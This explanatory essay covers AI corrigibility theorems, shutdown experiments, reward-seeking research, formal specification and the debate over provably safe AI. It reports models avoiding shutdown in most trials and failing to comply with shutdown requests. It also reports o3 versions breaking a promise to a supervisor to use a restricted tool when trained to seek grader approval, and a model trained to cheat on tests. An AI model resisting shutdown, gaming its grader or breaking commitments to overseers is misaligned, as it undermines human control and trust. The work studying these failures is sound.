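ε_plan is how far the agent's policy falls short of the best one, ε_model is the largest error in its learned utility, and the Δs are safety margins that depend on the weights. With the weights above, the margins are 240, 120 and 80, and the second bracket is 1/40. If the agent plans perfectly and learns each part to within 0.001, its total utility is off by at most 0.651 and the limit is 6.5 per cent, but the limit rises to 65 per cent if it learns each part only to within 0.01. The actual failure rate could be much lower.

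This calculation requires the error to be small in every possible situation. Nayebi's abstract mentions mean-squared error, which is an average, but the theorem uses the maximum error. A network with a tiny average error can still be badly wrong about a rare situation, and shutting down a powerful AI might be one.

The multi-round theorem covers agents that act repeatedly and create other agents. It assumes that every new agent inherits the same five parts, which satisfies the condition on successors. If an attacker changes those parts, no general procedure can decide whether the altered agent will ever misbehave.

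The agent must also care very little about the future, or it might give up deference now for a larger reward later. Nayebi says the theorem works if a reward loses at least about two-thirds of its value with each round of delay, but the limit seems to be stricter. The safety weights have to decrease, so their sum is more than four times the weight for caution. The theorem's condition then requires a reward to lose more than eight-ninths of its value each round. For more patient agents, Nayebi proposes clipping the rewards.

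Errors also add up quickly. At a discount of one-third, the formula for ten rounds multiplies the error term by 29,524, and a stronger discount makes the multiplier larger. Nayebi's guarantee of a net benefit over many rounds requires every safe round to be worth at least the task's maximum possible value. Even then, the formula would allow no error. The single-round results are therefore much more useful than the multi-round ones.

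### Corrigibility as the only goal

Nayebi's agent still has a task of its own, as its lowest priority. *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025) proposes removing that task, so that the agent's only goal would be to help a particular person, called the principal, to understand, guide and correct it. The agent would draw pictures of cats when asked, because ignoring an instruction would weaken the principal's control. It would protect itself only because the principal might need it as a tool, and it would shut down immediately on command.

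This is stricter than ordinary helpfulness. In one of Potham and Harms's examples, the principal tells the agent to throw away all the food in the pantry, and the agent gives the unexpired cans to a food bank instead. They count this as a failure because the agent is pursuing something other than the principal's control. They accept that an agent meeting their standard would also obey a bad principal, so they call for rules about who can be a principal and for technical limits on what the agent will do.

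The idea is attractive because no other goal competes with corrigibility. Potham and Harms also hope that a nearly corrigible agent would help its principal find and fix its remaining flaws. But their paper is a research plan with no theorems, and the goal is hard to define. Harms tried measuring a person's power as how well their values are satisfied when they act on them, minus how well those same values would be satisfied if they acted on different values. Harms later abandoned this formula because an agent could raise the score by making the second term very low, and might ruin the world to do so.

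### Do language models meet the conditions?

Like the theorems about ideal reasoning, these theorems assume an agent with a known decision rule. As Neth says, nothing in the transformer, the design behind most language models, obviously corresponds to a rule like maximising expected utility. Nayebi suggests ways to measure the five parts in a language model. For example, deference could be measured as the probability the model assigns to the symbol that ends its output. But training a model to score well on these measures does not ensure that it will maximise them in new situations. Testing it on sample questions also cannot establish the worst-case error that the theorem requires.

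Training might make a model corrigible by rewarding it for deferring to people, or it might teach the model to protect its goals. *The Veto Variable* (2026) reviews arguments for both possibilities and concludes that no result settles the question.

Experiments can at least measure how often models allow themselves to be shut down. Thorstad describes a study by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, who gave thirteen models maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next one would shut them down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 avoided shutdown 88 to 95 per cent of the time. When the prompt told them to allow shutdown, the rate fell to 2 per cent for o3 and 0 for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that this instruction took priority over all others reduced its rate to 2 per cent. Thorstad reasonably replies that the models had been told to finish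 a task and that clearer instructions mostly solved the problem, but a corrigible agent should not need such careful wording.

In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted shutdown requests into recordings of programming work and gave seven models a tool for checking whether each request was genuine. In 63,000 tests, the models failed to comply 0.8 to 3.6 per cent of the time, depending on the source of the recordings. The highest failure rate was 11.7 per cent, for Qwen 3.8 27B on one set of tasks. The tests measure only whether an agent stops when asked, not whether it would provoke a shutdown or build a helper that ignores one.

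In earlier runs without the checking tool, Qwen's rate of non-compliance on the same tasks was 47.5 per cent. Anthropic's Fable 5 had a rate of 23 per cent, compared with 0 with the tool. Some of this may have been justified caution, since anyone can stop a model that obeys every shutdown request. When Biyani and colleagues hid fake requests in files, Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped in 26 of 32 cases and Fable 5 in one. The tool lets a model check whether a request is genuine, but in recordings of real developers' work, 61 per cent of the failures to comply came after the model had confirmed that it was.

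## Specifications: stating what safe behaviour is

The requirement "the agent stops when someone asks it to" sets no deadline. An agent that is still running an hour after the request has not yet broken it, because it could still stop later. If the requirement is that the agent stops within 35 seconds of the request, an observer can time the agent and see whether it has failed. Such details matter, so computer scientists have developed exact ways to write them into specifications.

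### Safety and liveness

Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, treated a run of a program as an infinite sequence of states. (A program that stops repeats its last state forever.) A property is a set of such sequences, and a program has the property if all its possible runs are in the set. They distinguished two kinds:

- A **safety property** forbids something bad. Every run that violates it has a finite beginning that no continuation can repair.
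- A **liveness property** requires something good. Every finite beginning, however unpromising, has some continuation that satisfies it.

"The nursery never exceeds 23 degrees" is a safety property, because once the room reaches 24 degrees, nothing that happens later can undo the violation. "The nursery eventually reaches 20 degrees" is a liveness property, because a cold room could always warm up later. Adding a deadline turns it into a safety property, as it does for the requirement that the agent stop.

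Alpern and Schneider proved that every property *P* is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. The safety property contains the runs in *P*, plus every run that violates *P* without ever going irreparably wrong. The liveness property contains all possible runs except those added ones. Only the runs in *P* belong to both sets.

Safety and liveness properties need different kinds of proof. To prove a safety property, engineers look for a claim that is true at the start and stays true after every step, like the one used for the repaired heater controller. To prove a liveness property, they look for a quantity that keeps falling and cannot fall forever. While the heater is on, the number of degrees still needed to reach 20 falls by at least one every ten minutes, so the room eventually reaches 20 degrees. The distinction also affects monitoring, since a program that monitors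 a run can detect a broken safety property but never a broken liveness property.

In ordinary speech, "safe" covers both safety and liveness properties. People would not call a smoke alarm safe if it never went off, although "the alarm eventually sounds after a fire starts" is a liveness property. The technical term "safety property" also covers requirements unrelated to preventing harm, such as "the program never prints the letter q". Dalrymple and colleagues use "safe" broadly, to refer to the most important requirements on an AI system's behaviour.

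### Temporal logic

Temporal logic adds operators for time to ordinary logic. *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner, 2025) defines the usual ones. **G** *a* means that *a* is true now and always will be, and **F** *a* means that *a* is true now or will be at some point. For a self-driving car, "never collide" is **G** ¬*collision*, where ¬ means "not", and "eventually arrive" is **F** *arrived*. A car that never leaves an empty garage satisfies the first formula but not the second.

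A third operator, **U**, means "until". The formula ¬*collision* **U** *arrived* requires the car to arrive at some point and not to collide before then, but it allows a collision once the car has arrived. To rule that out, a designer has to write the two requirements separately, as **G** ¬*collision* and **F** *arrived*.

No real car is certain to meet either requirement, so engineers often need probabilities. *A logic for reasoning about time and reliability* (Hansson and Jonsson, 1994) introduced a logic for requirements such as a 98 per cent chance that a service responds within two seconds of a request. The logic applies to Markov chains, models in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current one.

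Suppose a delivery robot finishes its task with probability 0.90, has to start again with probability 0.09 and fails for good with probability 0.01. The specification limits the probability that it ever fails. If *p* is that probability, the robot either fails at once or starts again and faces the same probability *p*:

*p* = 0.01 + 0.09*p*, so *p* = 0.01/0.91 ≈ 0.01099

The robot therefore passes a limit of 0.011 and fails a limit of 0.010. The developers of PRISM, a probabilistic model checker, teach a similar example by adding up the possible paths. Here, adding 0.01 for failing on the first attempt, 0.09 × 0.01 for failing on the second, and so on gives the same total. For bigger models, a computer solves one equation for each state.

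A small change in the specification's wording can reverse the result. If it covers only the first attempt, the probability of failure is exactly 0.010 and the robot passes the stricter limit, but with two attempts the probability is 0.0109 and the robot fails. Small measurement errors can also change the result. If each attempt really fails with probability 0.0101 instead of 0.01, and finishes slightly less often, the total probability of failure rises to about 0.0111 and the robot fails both limits.

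### Requirements that compare several runs

Suppose a medical assistant program can read a patient's file, and it answers yes when a stranger asks whether the clinic opens on Friday. Nobody can tell from this run alone whether the answer leaks anything. If the program would have answered no for a patient with a different diagnosis, the stranger has learned something about the file.

Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, studied requirements of this type, which depend on how a system's runs relate to one another. A limit on the average response time over all runs is another example, because whether one slow response is acceptable depends on how fast the others are. Finkbeiner writes the strictest version of "leak no secret" as

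∀π ∀π′: (*l*_π ↔ *l*_π′) → **G** (*o*_π ↔ *o*_π′)

Here π and π′ are any two runs, *l* is the public input and *o* is the output an outsider can see. If the public inputs match, the outputs must always match, so the secret cannot affect them.

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so they would break this rule even if they leaked nothing. A looser rule requires only that the same outputs remain possible whatever the secret is. But a program that prints a secret bit 98 times in 100, and otherwise picks 0 or 1 at random, satisfies the looser rule while giving the secret away. Programmers also often start with a design that allows several behaviours and then narrow it down. Clarkson and Schneider point out that this narrowing can break a rule about leaks, although it can never break a requirement on single runs, such as "never collide". For example, a program that may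 print 0, 1 or the secret satisfies the looser rule, but a programmer could narrow it down to one that always prints the secret.

Dalrymple and colleagues note that reward functions, which score an AI's behaviour during training, typically cannot express requirements like these. They also want specifications that a system can satisfy completely, so that it has no incentive to keep raising its score.

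### Eight levels of specification

Dalrymple and colleagues rank specifications by how much safety they would provide if they worked. The table gives an example for each level.

| Level | Specification | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | A user runs AI-written code without reading or testing it |
| 1 | The intuitions of human judges | People rate a chatbot's replies |
| 2 | Ordinary language, interpreted by a black-box AI | A language model compares replies with a written content policy |
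| 3 | Hand-written formal rules for limited properties | A drone stays inside a fixed region |
| 4 | Formal logic in which neural networks define some concepts | A car stops for pedestrians, and a neural network decides what counts as one |
| 5 | Formal parts that AI writes and people audit | AI agents turn technical prose into formal descriptions of network messages, and engineers check each part |
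| 6 | Hand-written formal rules for comprehensive safety | A complete rulebook for how a self-driving car should behave |
| 7 | Everything people might want, in every context | None |

Level 3 is routine in engineering. The level 5 example is based on 3DGen, one of several systems that *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) surveys. 3DGen has produced descriptions of 20 standard formats, and another program turns these descriptions into code that provably follows them. Dalrymple and colleagues describe rulebooks for self-driving cars, but a rulebook reaches level 6 only if it covers everything that matters for safety.

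The order can be misleading because it leaves out the chance of success. A correct rule about where a drone may fly provides more safety than a failed attempt to write down everything people want.

### "Never gives harmful advice"

Dalrymple and colleagues use harmful chatbot advice to show how hard specification becomes outside engineering. A chatbot might recommend grapefruit juice for breakfast, which is fine for most people but can make some cholesterol drugs dangerous. Whether the advice is harmful depends on the user's medicines, the dose and whether the user follows the advice, so a verifier would need to model all of these.

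A designer could instead forbid advice that the chatbot believes is harmful. But nobody can reliably read a neural network's beliefs, and a chatbot that knows nothing about medicine would easily satisfy the rule.

The definition of harm that Dalrymple and colleagues propose is also a problem, because it depends on which outcome the designer treats as the default. Suppose a user is ill, and outcomes are scored from 0 to 1. The outcome is 0.3 if the chatbot stays silent, 0.6 if it gives decent advice and 0.7 if it gives the best possible advice.

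If the default is good health, scored at 0.8, then decent advice counts as harm even though it doubled the user's score, because it leaves the user below 0.8 and better advice was available. Only the best possible reply passes. If the default is what happens when the chatbot stays silent, decent advice passes, but silence can never count as harm, even when the user is describing a heart attack. Ammann gives a similar example of a specification, which limits the probability of a harmful outcome relative to doing nothing. This limit is too lenient when doing nothing is dangerous.

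Setting the default at 0.6, the result a competent adviser would have achieved, gives sensible answers here. Courts judge doctors in roughly this way, but they decide one case at a time after hearing from experts, while a chatbot's designer would have to set the default in advance for every conversation. Dalrymple and colleagues call their definition a starting point and admit that using it in a complex model of the world would be, "to put it mildly, a challenge".

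### Why proxies fail

When designers cannot define what they want, they often measure something related to it. Suppose a company cannot measure the harm its chatbot does, so it counts complaints. It considers three styles of advice:

| Style | Complaints per 1,000 users | Users harmed per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Hasty | 10 | 10 |
| Careful | 5 | 5 |
| Flattering, and discourages complaints | 1 | 12 |

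If the company compares only the hasty and careful styles, the one with fewer complaints is also the less harmful one. A more thorough search also finds the flattering style, which gets the fewest complaints but does the most harm. This illustrates Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes unreliable once someone starts optimising for it. A stronger optimiser searches more widely, so it is more likely to find cases where the measure doesn't match the real aim. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore warn that the specification for a very capable system may have to be highly accurate.

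Setting a target that the system can fully meet helps somewhat. If the company asks for at most five complaints per 1,000 users, careful advice meets the target and the system gains nothing by reducing complaints further. But flattering advice also meets the target, so the specification still permits it.

Developers face this problem whenever they train language models by reinforcement learning, because an automated grader scores the model's outputs and those scores stand in for what the developers want. In July 2026, researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, published evidence that training can teach a model to pursue the grader's approval. Such a model behaves just like a well-intentioned one as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. To tell the two apart, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues changed what the model believed about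 its grader (*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, 2026).

In one experiment, two copies of a model were each trained on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Each copy had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then found that it could not finish its task without it.

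The researchers did this with versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of its training. A late version broke its promise 87 per cent of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task, and 9 per cent if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For an earlier version, the rates were 40 and 24 per cent. In another example, chosen for its clarity, a user asked a late version for an odd number, but the model answered 4 after a stray block of data described a grader that rewards even numbers.

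*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, OpenAI's post about the study, explains why the method uses two copies with opposite beliefs. A model trained on documents about a grader's taste might adopt that taste for reasons other than reward-seeking. It might infer that users share the taste, or the documents might bring it to mind. The method also picked out a model that Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had trained to cheat on tests. On a harmless point of coding style, that model's two copies differed by 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. A second cheating model showed a much smaller change.

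The versions of o3 came from a training run without safety training, so these rates do not describe the model that OpenAI released. The upward trend was stronger on some tests than on others. Still, this is direct evidence that more training against a proxy can make a model pursue the proxy more strongly. That is worrying for anyone who hopes to remove the problem by training, because a model that correctly predicts what the grader will reward gets full marks, which leaves the training nothing to correct.

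### Learning what people want from their choices

Another approach is to infer a reward function from what people do. Dalrymple and colleagues report that with most kinds of data, even an infinite amount is not enough to determine a unique reward function.

Suppose a program watches parents adjust the nursery heater for years. They might be trying to keep the room between 18 and 23 degrees, or to keep the thermometer's reading in that range. As long as the thermometer is accurate, both goals lead to the same choices, so more observations of the same kind can't show which goal the parents have. The difference appears only when the program gets new options, such as holding an ice cube against the thermometer. A reward function that gives every outcome zero also fits the data, because under it no choice is a mistake.

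Assumptions about how people choose can matter as much as the data. For example, someone trying to give up smoking may still light a cigarette every evening. A program that assumes people always do what is best for them will infer that this person wants to smoke, while one that allows for temptation may infer the opposite from the same evenings. The learned reward function is usually another neural network, so people cannot simply read it to see which conclusion it encodes.

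The data are still useful despite these problems. Many of the reward functions that fit the data will lead to the same behaviour in familiar situations, and a designer can rule out some of the rest by asking questions or creating new situations. But a proof that a system maximises a learned reward is only as good as the reward, and uncertainty about the reward is greatest in new situations, where people most need the proof.

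### Making specification easier

Dalrymple and colleagues offer several replies to these difficulties, one of which is to specify the behaviour of the whole system instead of each part. A self-driving car's specification can forbid collisions without defining what its cameras should recognise. This works because a collision is a physical event with a fairly clear definition. The approach helps much less with a chatbot, because the specification would have to cover the chatbot's effect on the user's life, which is harder to define than the text of a reply.

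Designers can also choose a condition that is stricter than necessary but easier to state, such as requiring that an AI have no incentive to influence the outside world. A medical chatbot could be limited to quoting leaflets that doctors have approved. Anyone can check whether it follows this rule, but the chatbot becomes much less useful, and a leaflet that recommends fruit juice could still hurt someone. The best uses are narrow, such as a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain listed pathogens. That guarantee is valuable even though it does not cover unlisted pathogens.

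They also argue that other approaches to AI safety need a formal specification too, or at least a formal statement of what the AI should optimise. This is largely true, since a grader's score is a kind of specification. But developers who rely on graders and tests do not usually claim to have a proof, so a flawed specification weakens their argument less.

Their most promising suggestion is that AI could propose specifications, criticise them and find cases where two candidates disagree. A survey by Lahiri, a researcher at Microsoft, shows how this works for software. Lahiri uses the term "intent gap" for the difference between what a user means and what a program does, and wants AI to help close it by turning informal requests into specifications that a computer can check.

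A user who asks for a program that removes duplicates from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4 could want 1, 2, 3, 4, with one copy of each number, or 1, 3, 4, with every repeated number gone. A language model will pick one, usually the first. A single test with the expected answer would show which one the user wants. For more assurance, the user can add conditions that the program checks every time it runs, or a full logical specification that a verifier proves the program meets for all inputs. The most complete specifications allow a computer to generate the program from them.

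A system called TiCoder writes several candidate programs, looks for inputs on which they disagree and asks the user which answer is right. When a user asks for the elements that two lists share, TiCoder might ask whether [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] should give [2, 2]. If the user says no, TiCoder discards the programs that keep repeats. In a study of 15 professional developers, participants judged AI-written code correctly 84 per cent of the time with TiCoder, compared with 40 per cent without it.

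The specification itself may still be wrong, and only the user knows what they meant. Lahiri therefore recommends two automatic checks based on examples of correct behaviour. A good specification should accept the correct answers and reject altered versions of them. One AI-written specification, for finding the elements two lists share, required every element of the result to be in both lists, with no repeats. Expert reviewers had rated it as strong, but the second check exposed a flaw they had missed, since an empty list always passes. The specification also had to require that every shared element appears in the result.

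Most of this evidence comes from small, self-contained programs. Lahiri lists extending this work to real software as an open problem, along with specifying changes to existing code and choosing which questions are worth a user's time. TiCoder also depends on users recognising the right answer, which is easy for a list of numbers but not for advice on a career or a medical treatment, where the results may take years to appear. If models learn to please their graders, an AI critic might learn to produce criticism that merely looks convincing, so people should check its examples themselves.

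### Who sets the acceptable risk

Even a perfect specification language does not determine how much risk to allow. The delivery robot fails about 1.1 per cent of its tasks, and engineers cannot use mathematics alone to decide whether the limit should be 1.0 or 1.1 per cent. To meet the stricter limit, they would have to reduce the chance of failure on each attempt from 1 per cent to 0.91 per cent. That would prevent nearly a thousand failures a day in a fleet that handles a million tasks a day, but somebody has to decide whether it is worth the effort.

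A single number may not be enough to specify acceptable risk. An accident that kills ten people once a decade causes as many deaths on average as one that kills one person every year, but the public may be much less willing to accept it. Dalrymple and colleagues mention risk curves, which set a maximum yearly frequency for accidents of each size.

ARIA's programme includes research on how the public could help choose such limits. According to Ammann, ARIA is interested in ways for affected people to deliberate about acceptable risks, and in bargaining methods that can combine their preferences from incomplete information. Ammann expects that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust will increasingly depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to inspect carefully.

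Dalrymple and colleagues argue that formal specifications make democratic oversight easier because outsiders can read and challenge them. That is an advantage over a company's secret training process. But if expert reviewers can approve a specification that an empty list satisfies, most citizens will not spot a dangerous gap by reading formulas. They would need concrete examples of what a specification allows, including the worst ones.

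## World models: connecting a proof to the real world

An engineer can check the rule "switch the heater off whenever the thermometer shows 22 degrees or more" by reading the controller's program, because the rule only relates an input (the reading) to an output (the command). The claim "the nursery never exceeds 23 degrees" is about an outcome, so to check it the engineer also has to know how fast the room warms, which depends on the heater, the walls and the weather. Dalrymple and colleagues include a world model in their framework because, without one, a verifier can check only how a system's outputs relate to its inputs.

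Some jobs need only a simple world model. If an AI translates a program from one language to another, the main requirement is that both versions give the same results for the same inputs, so the world model only has to cover which inputs can occur and what an attacker can do. A medical AI needs a far more detailed model, because whether a treatment works depends on the patient's body and surroundings. Even so, a model can leave out whatever does not affect the specification, as the nursery model leaves out furniture.

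### Six levels of world model

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models, as they do specifications, by how much safety they would provide if they worked. Levels 2 and 3 use causal models that include probabilities.

| Level | World model | What it could be for the nursery |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | A controller trained on last winter's records |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | A neural network that predicts the next temperature |
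| 2 | A learned system that generates causal models, which people test against models they already have | A program that proposes many theories of how the room heats up |
| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | A theory in which a heating engineer has checked every equation |
| 4 | Models that someone has proved to be sound abstractions of physical laws | A limit on the warming rate, derived from the laws of heat flow |
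| 5 | None, because the specification must hold in every possible world | The rule "off at 22 or more", which the program follows whatever the room does |

A level 0 system still depends on assumptions about the world, which are implicit in its training data. A level 5 guarantee needs no such assumptions, but few useful requirements hold in every possible world.

Engineers have written models by hand for aircraft controllers and self-driving cars. For something as complicated as an economy, a computer would have to learn the model or write it. Language models could write it as a program that people can read and audit. Models learned directly from data often make confident but wrong predictions in new situations. One remedy is to approximate Solomonoff's method, which keeps many weighted theories instead of one. Researchers can test the result by checking whether it gives reasonable weight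 to models that scientists already trust.

One system can combine world models of different rigor. A self-driving car's designers might have a rigorous model of its sensors and a rough one of other drivers. A guarantee that depends on both is no more reliable than the rough model.

### Sound abstraction

The whole-degree model of the nursery failed because a real room can be at 21.9 degrees. A better model divides the temperature into bands one degree wide and records only which band the room is in. Band 20 runs from 20 degrees up to, but not including, 21. Suppose the heater warms the room by at least one degree and at most two in ten minutes. A room in band 20 can then be in band 21 or band 22 ten minutes later, so the model lists both.

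This is a sound abstraction, a simplified model in which every step that the real system can take has a counterpart. For a system without probabilities, the condition is

if *x* → *x*′ in reality, then *a*(*x*) → *a*(*x*′) in the model,

where *a*(*x*) is the band that contains the temperature *x*. If the room goes from 20.3 degrees to 21.7, for example, the model contains the step from band 20 to band 21. So if no path through the model reaches band 23, the real room never reaches 23 degrees.

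A search of this model rejects the controller that switches the heater off at 22 or above, because the heater stays on throughout band 21 and the next step can reach band 23. If the engineer lowers the threshold to 21, the heater stays on only in band 20 or below, and the room never gets past band 22.

The model also contains steps that may never happen. In band 18 with the heater off, the controller switches the heater on if the room is at exactly 18 degrees but not if it is at 18.5, so the model has to allow both. Extra steps like this can cause false alarms, but they cannot hide a violation. But too many make the model useless. With bands five degrees wide, any temperature between 20 and 25 degrees would count as a possible violation, so no controller that warmed the room to 20 could pass.

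A model can also be useful without being provably sound. Ammann describes a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained entirely in simulation. The contact between the ball and the bat's soft rubber was the hardest part to model, and the engineers approximated it with three extra springs. The approximation was good enough for the robot to beat most human players, but nobody had proved a limit on its error.

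### Sets of models, and people

Like the earlier weather model, the band model represents Knightian uncertainty because it lists two possible next bands without probabilities. If a model instead contains a set of probability distributions, the verifier has to use the worst one.

Suppose a safety valve sticks between 0.1 and 1 per cent of the time, depending on its supplier, and nobody knows who supplied it. The limit is 0.7 per cent. If an engineer treats the two extremes as equally likely, the average is 0.55 per cent and the design passes. A verifier that considers the whole range uses the worst case, 1 per cent, and rejects the design. ARIA is funding a modelling language that can express both the probability of an event and uncertainty about that probability.

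Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the world model specify a set of things each person might do, and that the verifier have to show that the system is safe for every combination. They doubt that anyone could build a model of human behaviour that was both accurate and easy to understand, since such a model would itself be a general AI.

For example, a car travelling at 10 metres per second that can brake at 5 metres per second squared takes two seconds to stop. If pedestrians never move faster than 3 metres per second, someone 6 metres from the car's lane cannot reach it in less than two seconds. The car is therefore safe if it brakes as soon as the person moves towards the lane, and nobody has to predict whether they will. But a person who sprints at 6 metres per second gets there in one second, while the car is still moving. The designer could include sprinting in the set of possible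 behaviours, but the car would then have to drive more slowly. If the set included everything people can physically do, such as jumping off a bridge in front of the car, the car could never drive.

### How model errors add up

Suppose the world model is wrong with probability at most *e* at each step, and someone has proved that a policy is safe in the model for *n* steps. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that the policy is then safe in the real world with probability at least

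(1 − *e*)ⁿ

The model is right at the first step with probability at least 1 − *e*, at both of the first two steps with probability at least (1 − *e*)², and so on. The proof applies as long as the model stays right.

For 1,000 steps, or about a week in the nursery, the result is about 0.37 if *e* is 0.001 and 0.99 if *e* is 0.00001. A 99 per cent guarantee for a year would need an error rate below about one in 5.2 million.

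The calculation assumes that the chance of an error at each step is at most *e*, whatever happened in earlier steps. Suppose someone tests the building's boiler once in every run of 1,000 steps, at a random step, and the test overheats the room. Each step has a 0.001 chance of being the test step, but every run includes a test, so the chance of staying safe for a whole run is 0, not 0.37. If engineers know only the overall error rate for each step, the highest chance of safety they can guarantee over *n* steps is 1 − *ne*. For 1,000 steps, that is 0 when *e* is 0.001 and 0.99 when *e* is 0.00001.

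The real figure can also be much better than the one the formula gives, because many errors are harmless and errors often occur in the same run. If all the errors fall in one run out of a thousand, the other 999 are safe.

Engineers also have to estimate *e*, the chance of an error at each step. To show by testing, with 95 per cent confidence, that *e* is below 0.00001, they would need about 300,000 steps without an error, in conditions like those the system will meet. A capable AI makes those conditions hard to reproduce. If it searches a model for the best plan, it may pick one that looks good only because the model is wrong about it.

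Ammann suggests verifying a system for a short period and then verifying it again. With an error rate of 0.001 per step, a ten-step guarantee holds with probability 0.99. Over a hundred such periods in a row, that probability still falls to 0.37, unless engineers correct the model between periods or a backup controller takes over when the model fails.

### The dispute over useful models

*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposes building advanced AI so that it provably meets human requirements, and calls this the only path that guarantees control. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) objects that proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to the physical world.

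One of Dickson's examples is the computer system that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. NASA engineers used formal verification to show that the system was free of internal design errors, but they did not prove that the rover would land. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about a fifth of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would have reduced the failure rate only from about 50 per cent to about 40 per cent.

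Ammann again answers that a model can be imprecise and still sound. In a comment on Ammann's response, Hatfield-Dodds called the claim that anyone could build sound models that were also informative "risible" and asked for a demonstration. Anyone can make a model sound by allowing almost everything to happen, but it is hard to rule out enough to prove something useful without also ruling out something that can really occur.

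Dalrymple and colleagues argue that a dangerous AI would itself need good models of the world, so if an AI can carry out complicated plans reliably, it must be possible to model the world accurately enough. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because an attacker needs to know about only one weakness, while a defender needs a model that covers all of them.

### Whether physics is a usable base

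For level 4, engineers would have to prove that their models follow from the laws of physics. Dalrymple and colleagues think current physical theories are completely accurate in some domains. Physicists do not have a complete theory of quantum gravity, but its effects do not seem to matter for today's AI. The specification would also have to require that the AI never moves the system outside the domains where the theories hold.

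In the discussion under Dickson's post, Omohundro supported this idea with an argument from the physicist Sean Carroll, who holds that the known laws of physics cover everything in everyday life. Another reader replied that nobody can calculate what those laws imply for most everyday events, so nobody would notice an exception. Someone who knew only quantum field theory could not work out how ice behaves under pressure. Scientists usually start from measurements of water or steel, not from particles.

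Omohundro answered a similar objection by pointing out that a proof does not have to simulate anything. Consider a weight of mass *m* on a frictionless spring of stiffness *k*. Its energy, ½*mv*² + ½*kx*², never changes. If *m* is 1 kilogram, *k* is 4 newtons per metre and someone releases the weight from rest half a metre from the centre, the energy is 0.5 joules. The weight can therefore never go more than half a metre from the centre or faster than 1 metre per second, however long it swings. The nursery proof similarly relied on a condition that every step preserves. A reader doubted that anyone would find such neat conditions for large neural networks. Omohundro agreed that the networks' behaviour would be hard to predict in detail, but still expected engineers to be able to prove that the networks stayed within set limits.

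Omohundro also mentioned the world's five million bridges. Engineers have precise rules for designing bridges, and a proof checker could confirm that an AI's design follows them. This guarantee would be valuable, but it would rest on what engineers have learned from earlier bridges, not on a derivation from particle physics. Level 3 looks much more achievable than level 4.

### DNA, servers and human minds

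Much of the argument concerns machines that make DNA. Hatfield-Dodds says that requiring proof that a sequence is safe for humans is asking for "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". Dickson compares the task with a leading 2022 simulation, which covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, with two billion atoms. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, and a virus may take years to cause harm.

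The measurements a world model needs are missing too. When Google's scientists mapped a millionth of a human brain, the data filled 1.4 petabytes. Dalrymple and colleagues admit in a footnote that even perfect knowledge of physics would not show whether a molecule is toxic without facts about human cells. Ammann replies that a model needs complete data only if its predictions have to be exact.

The two sides often have different requirements in mind:

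| Requirement for the machine | What the model has to cover | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| It makes only sequences on an approved list | The machine, and people who might tamper with it | It blocks harmless new sequences, and the list may contain mistakes |
| It makes no virus that can enter a human cell | How a virus interacts with the surface of a cell | It misses other kinds of harm |
| It makes nothing that could hurt anyone | Human biology, and what people do with the product | It is far beyond present science |

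Omohundro says the proposal was for an approved list drawn up by a biosafety board. Such a list needs no model of the human body. But the 2023 paper also called for AI that designs only molecules that are provably safe for humans, so the harder version that the critics addressed did come from the paper.

Even an approved list requires a guarantee about hardware. Dickson asks how a buyer could know that their machine matches the one described in the proof, with no hidden changes to its circuits. Ammann proposes combining cryptographic authentication with tamper-resistant hardware.

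Ammann also proposes the cell-entry requirement. The verifier would check whether any pairing of a virus protein with a protein on the surface of human cells could let the virus in. A virus with 30 proteins and human cells with 3,000 kinds of surface protein would give 90,000 pairs to check, each in a patch of membrane about 100 nanometres in radius, which is far less work than simulating a body. The test would also reject some helpful gene therapies, which is acceptable in a deliberately cautious model.

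It may not be cautious enough, though. Influenza viruses attach to sugars on the cell's surface, so a model that covered only proteins would miss this interaction. Someone could also use gene-editing tools to put a harmful sequence into a cell, as Dickson notes. Ammann thinks the full scheme, which includes a store of antibodies against dangerous proteins, is too hard for current technology.

A reader of Dickson's post showed that the same difficulty arises in software. Suppose a company wants to prove that its program will never harm anyone else's computer, but a server somewhere on the internet runs an old version of the database program MySQL with an undiscovered bug that a certain series of ordinary requests would trigger. Proving that the program sends only properly formed requests would not rule out the harm, because every request in that series is properly formed. The world model would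 have to include the code of every server the program might contact. Software is still easier to model than a human body, because a computer can reproduce a server's behaviour exactly and nobody can do that for a body.

The company could let its program contact only servers on a list, but that would make the program much less useful. Omohundro prefers to secure the servers. If a server's owner proves that no sequence of requests can break it, nobody has to model the programs that send the requests. This is a good approach for power grids and other critical systems, whose owners can replace the software, but it does not help with things that nobody can redesign.

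A proof about the server would not stop every attack either. *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety* explains that attackers can still exploit differences between the specification and the real world, or side channels, which are unintended signals such as a program's timing or power use.

Human minds are among the things that nobody can redesign. One commenter asked Ammann for a sound model of human psychology, to show that an AI could not manipulate its users. Another reader suggested assuming that manipulating a person takes at least *N* bits of information. This builds on Ammann's idea of requiring a proof that the AI's answer is the only correct one. The AI can then only give that answer or decline, so each response conveys at most one bit. After 20 questions, it could have sent at most 20 bits, or one of about a million messages.

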